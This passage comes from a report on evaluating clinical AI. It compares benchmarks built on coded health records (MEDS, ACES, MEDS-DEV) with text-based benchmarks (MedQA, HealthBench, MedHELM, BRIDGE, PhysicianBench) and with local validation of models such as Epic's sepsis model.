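| Input window | Everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission, with at least five events |
| Gap window | The 48 hours after admission, with no discharge, death or new admission |
| Target window | From the end of the gap to the next discharge or death |
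| Label | Positive if the target window ends in death |

For a patient who arrives at 08:00 on Monday, the model receives the record up to 08:00 on Tuesday. If the patient is still in hospital at 08:00 on Wednesday, the label is positive if they die on Friday and negative if they go home that day. ACES drops patients who go home or die on Tuesday evening, although an accurate warning on Tuesday morning would have been most urgent for those who died. A doctor may well object to this rule, but anyone can read it and change it by editing a line or two and rerunning the program.

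A researcher can use the task at another hospital by replacing only the predicates. ACES then produces a table with each patient's number, the prediction time and the label. Xu and colleagues extracted a similar task from part of MIMIC-IV, covering 47,954 patients, in about six minutes.

A task definition can run without errors and still produce a useless test. Another of the team's tasks is to predict whether a heart scan will show weak pumping within nine months of an electrocardiogram. Of the same 47,954 patients, 14 qualified. ACES can't show whether this is because few patients had the scan or because the results are stored elsewhere, such as in a free-text report.

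OHDSI's own tool for this job, ATLAS, lets researchers without programming skills define a group of patients, provided the data is in OMOP. OHDSI members also write shared "phenotypes", which are rules for finding patients with a condition from their records. In a forum thread called *Phenotype Phebruary Day 29*, they worked on acute kidney injury and argued that the definition should ideally use laboratory values such as creatinine, because diagnosis codes miss too many cases.

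### Sending the test to the hospitals

MEDS-DEV, short for MEDS Decentralized, Extensible Validation, combines these pieces into a benchmark. Researchers contribute ACES task files and training recipes, which are programs that train a given type of model from scratch. According to the MEDS project's description, a local team with access to a hospital's data then does the following:

1. It converts the records to MEDS and writes the predicates.
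2. It runs ACES to find the patients and their labels.
3. It trains each model on most of the patients and has it make predictions for the rest.
4. It scores the predictions and sends the scores to the public collection.

The patient data stays in the hospital, and the team shares only the scores, a description of the data and the predicates. In principle, dozens of hospitals could each fill in part of one large table of scores by model, task and data set, even though no research group could see all the records.

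MEDS-DEV tests whether a method works when each hospital trains its own model. It doesn't test whether a model trained at one hospital works at another, which is what a hospital buying software would want to know. It currently supports only yes-or-no tasks, so it can't include predicting how many days a patient will stay. Its main score is the AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. Outsiders can't check a score from a private hospital any better than before, though they can run the same recipe and task on their own data.

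The largest open question is whether tasks carry over from one hospital to another. Pollet and McDermott used these tools to compare 12 algorithms on two American databases. They wrote ten clinically meaningful tasks for each database and tried to keep the two lists as similar as they could, but they treated only six tasks as the same concept in both. Acute kidney injury is on both lists but is not one of the six. A general practice in Britain and a hospital in India would probably share fewer tasks than these two databases, which both include many intensive care patients.

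### How far MEDS has spread

The MEDS team described the format and related tools in *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, on 28 May 2026. *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, summarises the paper's figures. Twenty-one institutions in 12 countries have adopted MEDS, and it has supported 27 papers and preprints, 17 data sets or data formats and 12 training algorithms. Projects that used it needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code.

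That is quick progress for a format that appeared in 2024, but the figures come from its developers. The paper has authors at 14 institutions, so many of the 21 may be theirs. MEDS tools were between 1.9 and nearly 40,000 times faster than what they replaced, a range too wide to give much idea of what a typical user would gain. Wu and colleagues, who favour common standards, say adoption of both OMOP and MEDS is still incomplete.

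The MEDS team acknowledges several weaknesses. The format is for research, and hospitals can't use it directly to run AI at the bedside. It doesn't replace OMOP, which is better for searching a database and selecting groups of patients. It has no shared vocabulary, and the documentation says it still needs work, including standard tools to convert units and vocabularies and to catch impossible values. In the talk to OHDSI on 19 May, McDermott described MEDS as a format for predictions "within a single dataset". OHDSI (2026) devoted that community call to possible collaboration with MEDS, so the two groups see their formats as complementary. A converter from OMOP to MEDS already exists.

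### Objections and replies

Critics of common data models say conversion loses detail. A hospital may have separate codes for creatinine from its main laboratory and from a bedside device, and a hurried translator may map both to the same standard concept. Xu and colleagues cite possible data loss in OMOP as a reason to prefer simple event tables, though they don't measure how much is lost. OMOP does keep the original code in a separate column, so a researcher who knows the hospital can often recover the distinction. MEDS avoids the problem by not translating, but this leaves differences between hospitals, such as their laboratory units, for researchers to resolve later. Converting from OMOP to MEDS also can't restore detail lost in an earlier conversion.

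The next objection is cost, because converting records takes engineers and people who know the hospital's codes, and both are scarce. The usual reply is that hospitals are already paying for this work many times over. *Uncharted* (Fries, 2024), a set of slides by one of the MEDS developers, cites a 2017 estimate that a prototype model costs more than $200,000. Tom Pollard, who works on both MIMIC and MEDS at MIT, told MIT Jameel Clinic that the format lets hospitals evaluate AI on their own patients "without requiring every institution to rebuild the same data pipeline from scratch". AI is also making the programming cheaper. Pollet and McDermott had AI coding agents rebuild all 12 of their algorithms, one agent for each. An agent could presumably draft a predicate file too, but someone who knows how the hospital records dialysis would still have to check it.

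The reply about cost is weaker for small hospitals. *A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to AI-Powered Healthcare Platforms* (2025), about a different system for running AI on hospital data, warns that the initial investment may keep out smaller institutions without the expertise or money. MEDS lowers the barrier, since it requires three fields where OMOP has 400. But a hospital that takes part in MEDS-DEV also needs computers to train the models and enough patients to train them on, and a rural hospital may have neither. If mostly university hospitals join, the benchmark will cover more hospitals but much the same kinds of patients. Apart from OMOP and FHIR, the ready-made converters in McDermott's talk are for seven public research databases from the United States, Europe and South Korea, which mainly cover patients in intensive care or surgery.

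A shared format also doesn't make hospitals alike. The same 2025 paper notes that differences in coding and record completeness can affect a model's performance even if every site follows the same procedure. The MEDS team largely accepts this, which is why it wants each hospital to train its own model. McDermott told Columbia DBMI that a cancer centre will look at patient data very differently from a children's primary care clinic. On this view, a shared benchmark can show which methods tend to work, but each hospital still has to check the model it trains.

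At least one recent system suggests that common formats are still useful, even though language models can read records in almost any layout. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* describes a tool that lets a language model search the records of a large academic medical centre, so that a researcher can ask questions in ordinary language. Those records are in OMOP, and the tool shows the queries behind each answer so that an expert can check them. A standard layout makes both the searching and the checking easier.

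Shared formats are weakest on free text. OMOP and MEDS can both store a clinical note, but a task definition in ACES can't use its text. If the only evidence that a patient had a stroke is a sentence in the discharge summary, someone has to extract that fact first, or the patient will count as not having had a stroke.

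## The case for testing on clinical text and expert-written cases

Researchers who favour text-based benchmarks point out that a large language model (LLM) can read a discharge summary without anyone first turning it into codes. Clinicians do much of their work by reading and writing prose, and many codes in a record exist for billing. These researchers therefore think a test should show a model what a clinician would read and judge what the model writes. Text-based tests are also easier to move between institutions, because every model can answer the same written cases and no hospital has to convert its tables or work out which of its local codes mean dialysis.

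Testing on clinical text and expert-written cases takes three forms: exam questions, conversations scored against criteria written by doctors, and tasks built on real clinical documents. Exam questions are the easiest to score but the least like clinical work.

### Exam questions

MedQA is the best-known set of exam questions for medical AI. Each question describes a patient in a short paragraph and offers several possible answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers had tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA. Exam questions are popular because they contain no private data, have one agreed answer each and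 cost almost nothing to score.

MedQA no longer separates the best models. In September 2026, OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI tools for doctors, reported the first perfect score, with a model called Darwin (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Other knowledge tests are nearing the same point. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight recent models on eight shortlisted benchmarks and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100 on them.

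Darwin scored lower on MedXpertQA, another medical benchmark, with 72.8% according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Its perfect MedQA score is also hard to interpret because the questions are public and may have been in the model's training data. OpenEvidence's cofounder raised the same objection, data contamination, when an academic study tested the company's product on MedQA and HealthBench, as Spichak (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

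A deeper criticism, which would apply even if no question had leaked, concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers can't measure depression directly and rely on questionnaires. Researchers check whether a questionnaire's scores match psychiatrists' diagnoses and predict later episodes, and whether its questions cover all the main symptoms.

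The same checks are possible for MedQA. A hospital could match exam questions to the charts of similar patients and see whether a model that does well on the questions also diagnoses the patients correctly. It could also count how many of its patients' conditions appear in the questions. Alaa and colleagues ran trial experiments of this sort with real clinical data and report significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

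Licensing exams have passed some of these checks for people. Researchers have studied how doctors' exam scores relate to their later careers, and examiners have refined the questions for human candidates over decades. But doctors who pass have also spent years with patients, so the exam only has to test their knowledge. A model may have that knowledge without the skills doctors learn from treating patients. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares relying on exam scores to judging someone's driving by a written test alone.

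Exam questions can still help screen out weak models, because a low score is a good reason to reject one. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) tested three small open models, the kind a hospital with little computing power might run. They scored between 19% and 41% on one set of clinical knowledge questions. However, a high score is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a ward.

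### Conversations scored against doctors' criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a more realistic test. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 scoring criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Some involve patients and others health workers. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model has to reply.

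Every conversation has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. A criterion is worth positive points if it describes something a good reply should do, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. Another LLM reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points in the rubric (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

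Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined urgently | +10 | Yes |
| Asks how the baby is feeding and breathing | +5 | No |
| Suggests aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%. A reply that only asked about feeding and breathing would earn 5 out of 15, or 33%, even though it never sent the baby to a doctor. Some doctors would rank those two replies the other way round, so the points assigned to each criterion matter as much as the criteria. A reply that only suggested aspirin would score −53%. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and only then limits the result to between 0 and 100%.

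HealthBench scores rose quickly, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. By late 2026 the test had much the same problem as MedQA, with models' scores close together, though at a lower level. InclusionMed excluded it because the scores of eight models, from OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra down to small open models, had a standard deviation of no more than four points. Average scores also don't show how poor the worst replies are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, notes that worst-case performance was about a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

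OpenAI followed it with HealthBench Professional in 2026. Its 525 cases come from 15,079 conversations that doctors had with a model, according to *MDIA* (2026). About a third come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI made hard conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. Doctors who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

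Doctors can score below half without getting most of their answers wrong, because a rubric gives points for everything that could usefully be mentioned, and a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. The MedHELM team similarly complained that the original HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies. HealthBench Professional now adjusts scores for length. *MDIA* raises the separate concern that the company that wrote the test also sells models that are scored on it.

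InclusionMed applies OpenAI's test to models from several companies as an outside check. Its ten highest-ranked models all did best on communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. The median was 47.0 on medical calculations and 48.8 on safety and ethics, where scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Psychiatry and paediatrics had the lowest medians among the specialties. These breakdowns are more useful to a hospital than the overall ranking, although some rest on few cases. The five-benchmark collection has only 34 calculation tasks.

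Written cases have a problem similar to that of codes, because medical advice depends on the country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Some of the original criteria expected a foreign emergency number or followed American categories of high blood pressure. The team scored the same replies from 18 models against a plain translation of the criteria and against the adapted version. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from repeating the grading alone. A translated benchmark can therefore rank models roughly correctly while marking advice that is good for Japan as wrong.

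### Tasks from clinical practice

MedHELM, a project led from Stanford, began with a draft list of 98 medical tasks. The team grouped them into 21 subcategories and five broad categories: supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. It then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions to place each subcategory in one of the five categories, and they agreed with the team's placement 96.7% of the time. The clinicians rated the list's completeness at 4.21 out of 5 and sent 107 comments, and the team expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

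The team then looked for a test for each subcategory and assembled 37 benchmarks. Of these, 19 already existed, five were new versions of older data sets and 13 were new. Twelve of the new ones use health records, partly in response to the finding that only 5% of studies used data from real patient care. Fourteen data sets are private, so researchers send in a model and the team runs it in a secure environment.

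The clinicians' list is an advance on picking whatever exam is available, but the benchmarks cover it thinly. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, and 37 benchmarks can't represent 121 tasks in any depth. The results still show a pattern that exams would miss. Nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. They had particular trouble calculating medical values from a patient's notes and assigning billing codes.

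*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard Medical School and its partner hospitals, is larger and concentrates on reading. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, including 35 in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish. Sixty-eight of the tasks use hospital notes or published case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include finding every drug side effect in a note, assigning diagnosis codes, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and summarising a hospital stay. Unlike exam questions, the notes contain abbreviations, non-standard expressions and irregular layouts.

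Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that the best of 95 models tested scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, compared with scores as high as 92% on medical exams.

### How much of the BRIDGE gap is real

The 92 and the 44.8 may come from different models. In the 2025 version of the study, which covered 52 models, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, had an exam score of 92 and a BRIDGE score of 44.2. The public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE* (2025), lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44.84. The two BRIDGE scores are close, but it matters much more that the 92 and the 44.8 measure different things.

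An exam score is the percentage of correct answers, while the BRIDGE score is an average of several measures. For classification tasks, BRIDGE counts correct answers. For extraction tasks, it uses an F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false finds. For writing tasks, it uses ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "patient denies chest pain" and a model writes "no chest pain reported", the meaning is the same, but the two phrases share only two of four single words, one of three word pairs, and a longest common sequence of two words out of four. BRIDGE averages these three results, so the correct answer scores 0.44.

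The scores of the model that led the leaderboard in April 2026, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, show how much is mixed together in its average of 46.74:

| Task | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions in Russian | Correct answers | 98.0 |
| Predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes | Correct answers | 87.1 |
| Summarising a hospital stay from MIMIC-IV | Shared words | 18.2 |
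| Assigning tumour codes to Spanish notes | Correct answers | 0 |

The high mortality score may mean little. In the MIMIC-III benchmark described earlier, about 13% of patients died in hospital, so a model that always predicted survival would be right about 87% of the time. The BRIDGE task may use a somewhat different group of patients, but the comparison is still a reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 32.9 on the same task, presumably because it predicted death far too often. This task accounts for about a third of Gemma's lead over Gemini in the overall average.

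The zero probably reflects the models' lack of a code list. All the leading models score below 2 on the Spanish tumour codes, and Wu and colleagues point out that many LLMs have no built-in table of medical codes. Human coders look codes up, but a test that withholds the code list mostly measures a model's memory. A model connected to the list might do much better.

Answer formats and labels also lower the scores. When an answer didn't follow the required format, the team replaced it with a random label or counted it as empty. Showing a model five solved examples before each task raised the best score from 44.2 to 55.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 11.7 points, and 51 of the 52 models improved. Five random examples can't teach a model much medicine, so most of the gain probably came from learning what the task required. The team took the correct answers from the original data sets and couldn't check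 them. Some of these answers are code-based labels, which later parts of this report examine.

The models are also old. The newest commercial model among the leaders is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, partly because privacy rules limited the team to models it could run inside approved hospital systems. Newer models roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on HealthBench, but the best BRIDGE score without examples rose only from 44.2 to 46.7 in the year to April 2026. Either the strongest new models would score much higher on BRIDGE, or its scoring method keeps scores low. Nobody has published BRIDGE scores for the leading models of late 2026, which would help show which explanation is right.

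BRIDGE also has no human score, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters because doctors scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, so a score of 44.8 on BRIDGE doesn't prove that LLMs misunderstand more than half of clinical text. BRIDGE gives better evidence about how models compare on the same task. For example, several models specially trained on medical text did worse than the general models they were built from.

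### Agents in a simulated record system

Better evidence that clinical work is harder than exams comes from late-2026 models working inside a simulated hospital system. In PhysicianBench, which InclusionMed ran on 22 models, an LLM agent receives an instruction about a patient, searches the record through the FHIR data exchange standard, takes the necessary actions and documents them. The test has 100 cases from 21 specialties and 670 checkpoints. Programs check what the agent changed in the record, and its reasoning and notes are graded against a rubric. The agent succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

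Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 62%. It passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints, so much of its shortfall comes from the all-or-nothing rule. The rule is strict but sensible, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the agent then orders the wrong dose. Across the ten highest-ranked models, the median failure rate was 17.4% for carrying out actions and 12.8% for clinical reasoning. With 100 cases and one attempt each, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so Fable's lead over the two models that scored 61% and 59% could be due to chance.

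Agent tests also rank models differently from conversation tests. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on InclusionMed's two reasoning tests, one of which is HealthBench Professional, but scored only 46% on PhysicianBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model with a lower reasoning score, scored 55%. A hospital that chose an agent based on conversation results could choose badly. On administrative tasks, such as getting an American insurer's approval for a treatment, no model succeeded in more than about a quarter of attempts.

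This evidence comes from a narrow base, as do the benchmarks built on coded records. InclusionMed collected 388 candidate benchmarks, of which 88% included English and only 104 came with everything needed to rerun them. In the five it used, researchers could identify the country for 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. None of the five was designed mainly to test help for patients.

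### Whether the graders can be trusted

Free-text answers need a grader, and doctors often disagree about them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether a reply met a criterion. Two to five doctors judged each case, and in 22.5% of cases they didn't all agree. Disagreement was most common, at 30%, for criteria about asking the user for more information. It was about 26% for criteria about emergency referrals, which are among the situations where a wrong reply does the most harm.

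The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so unusually harsh or lenient doctors accounted for little of the disagreement. The wording of the criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when medicine itself has no clear answer. Test writers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by adding the missing details, though missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

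Disagreement among doctors is normal. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies. Defenders of rubrics can also argue that random disagreement matters less when comparing models, because it averages out over thousands of criteria. A shared preference, such as a liking for long replies, would not average out.

The more common worry is that LLMs grade other LLMs. Doctors can't reread thousands of replies every time a company releases a model, so OpenAI had GPT-4.1 grade HealthBench. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO*, a 2026 study, found something similar for an open model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698 on a measure of agreement with doctors, compared with 0.672 for the doctors themselves. Specific criteria seem to help. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from an LLM that worked through a rubric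 had a correlation of 0.54 with doctors' scores, compared with 0.26 for an LLM that judged the whole answer.

MedHELM used three LLMs as a jury. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians themselves. However, this result comes from only 56 answers, and the jury was hardly better than BERTScore, a much simpler automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, which reached 0.44.

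Matching the average doctor is a modest standard for a grader if doctors often disagree, and it doesn't make scores from different graders comparable. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones. No single correction can fix this, so the paper compares models only under the same grader and doesn't set its results beside OpenAI's. Rewriting the criteria may not solve the problem either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made LLM graders agree more with each other but not with people.

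### Tidy cases and real users

Written cases are tidier than real records because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter, while a doctor has to find them among hundreds of entries, some of them wrong. OpenAI produced the HealthBench conversations partly by machine and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses. Advocates of text-based tests reply that the tests are moving towards real material, such as the clinicians' chats in HealthBench Professional and the hospital notes in BRIDGE. However, real notes bring back the privacy restrictions and doubtful labels that written cases avoid.

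A test can also leave out the person who uses the model. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read medical scenarios, decided what might be wrong and chose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

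When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always use the models' correct suggestions. The researchers found that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

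The experiment's participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But even recent products make errors that an exam score wouldn't reveal. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for the public, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of true emergencies. In the paper's own results, OpenEvidence, which is meant for doctors, leaned towards caution. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test such systems with human users before offering them to the public.

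## The case for testing each model where it will be used

Some researchers doubt that results from one hospital, even from a careful study with real users, carry over to the next. On this view, no shared benchmark can show whether a model is safe on a particular hospital's wards, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards.

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that it is usually impossible to build a model that works everywhere. In their imaginary example, hospital A builds a model to warn of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model works well there but predicts poorly at hospital B, a rural partner, because it learned patterns that hold only under hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use, which hospital B lacks. They see no reason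 for hospital A to stop using a model that helps its patients. They also suspect that the demand for general models has commercial causes, since a company can spread its costs by selling one model to every hospital. In their view, this often produces models that do poorly or moderately in many places instead of well in one.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument from statistics in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. External validation, testing a model on patients from another hospital or period, gives "only a snapshot" of one setting. Good results at dozens of hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next. They also question journals that require one external validation with every new model, because researchers may then report whichever test went well.

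### Why a score belongs to one place and time

The mix of patients affects a model's AUROC even if the model stays the same. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles and people in septic shock, and a model can fairly easily rank the second group as higher risk. In intensive care nearly everyone is very ill, so the predicted risks lie closer together. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the same model, within a single hospital group, Mass General Brigham, had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

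A model's performance can also depend on a hospital's equipment and routines. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When its developers compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is almost chance. The model had apparently relied on how the hospital handled suspected fractures, which another hospital may do differently.

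Futoma and colleagues point out that many intensive care patients die after doctors stop treatment, partly because of the patient's wishes. A mortality model therefore partly predicts who will have treatment withdrawn, and hospitals make that decision differently. Hospitals also have different coding habits, which change both a model's inputs and the label it has to predict.

Time has the same effect as distance. EuroSCORE is a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

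| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The predictions went from about 1.4 to 2.7 times too high, partly because care improved while the patients got older. The AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and did not steadily decline.

A useful model can also make its own predictions look wrong. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness, the warning counts as a false alarm.

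### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

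In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

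Part of the gap comes from differences in study methods, not only from moving the model to a new hospital. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Later validations of the same model have reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and differences in method explain some of that range. Dutta and colleagues cite a study with an AUROC of 0.83 that used diagnosis codes, and one with 0.47 that counted only predictions made before treatment began.

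In a comparison of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each health system train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare them, the team found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

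| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. The study can't show how much local training helped, because no site ran the model without it. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the study then used to identify sepsis, which would inflate the scores.

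By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of these tests were of its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate locally (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

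### A Boston model in Berlin

Researchers at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, tested more directly whether a model trained on MIMIC works elsewhere. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), they used neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV to predict, every hour, whether a patient would develop sepsis within six hours. They applied these networks without retraining to BerlinICU, a data set of 40,132 intensive care admissions from 2012 to 2021, of which 4,134 involved sepsis.

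The model's AUROC fell from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin. With the model set to catch 80% of sepsis cases in each place and repeat alarms silenced for four hours, each patient without sepsis set off about 1.4 false alarms a day in Boston and 3.4 in Berlin. Performance can also drop within one country. In an earlier study, the AUROC of models trained on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.07 on the Swiss HiRID data, 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.10 on eICU, which is also American.

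The result also depended on the evaluation method. The 0.67 comes from scoring every hourly prediction, which the team considers closest to practice. A second method, common in published studies, scores one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis begins. It gave 0.61 in Berlin but a slightly higher score than the hourly method in Boston. It is unrealistic because ward staff don't know in advance when sepsis will begin.

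The third method takes each patient's highest score during the stay. In Berlin it gave about the same result as the hourly method, but it penalises the model for long stays, because more predictions mean more chances of a high score by accident. When the team shortened the records of patients without sepsis to lengths typical of patients with it, the AUROC rose by 0.08. The same model at the same hospital can therefore have an AUROC anywhere from 0.61 to roughly 0.75, depending on the evaluation method.

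Some of the performance loss in Berlin may come from the sepsis label. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the team inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Competing definitions of sepsis affect any such comparison.

### What a local test involves

Local testing usually starts with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its predictions. Dutta and colleagues describe one at Mass General Brigham. They trained Epic's second version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the team compared the stored scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters. A silent trial doesn't affect patients' care, and doctors' reactions to alerts don't distort the results.

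The next step is to check calibration, which means grouping patients by predicted risk and counting how many in each group had the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration at least as important as ranking, and more likely to go wrong in a new place. In their example, a clinic offers a biopsy when the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many men will have a biopsy they don't need. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk, and Dutta and colleagues judged the calibration relatively poor. A hospital can often correct poor calibration by converting scores into the outcome rates it observes locally.

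The hospital then has to choose a threshold for alerts. With a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those had sepsis. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, a threshold of 18 was the best compromise, catching 69% of cases and flagging 36% of patients. At every threshold, at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many nurses are free to check them, which no benchmark can measure.

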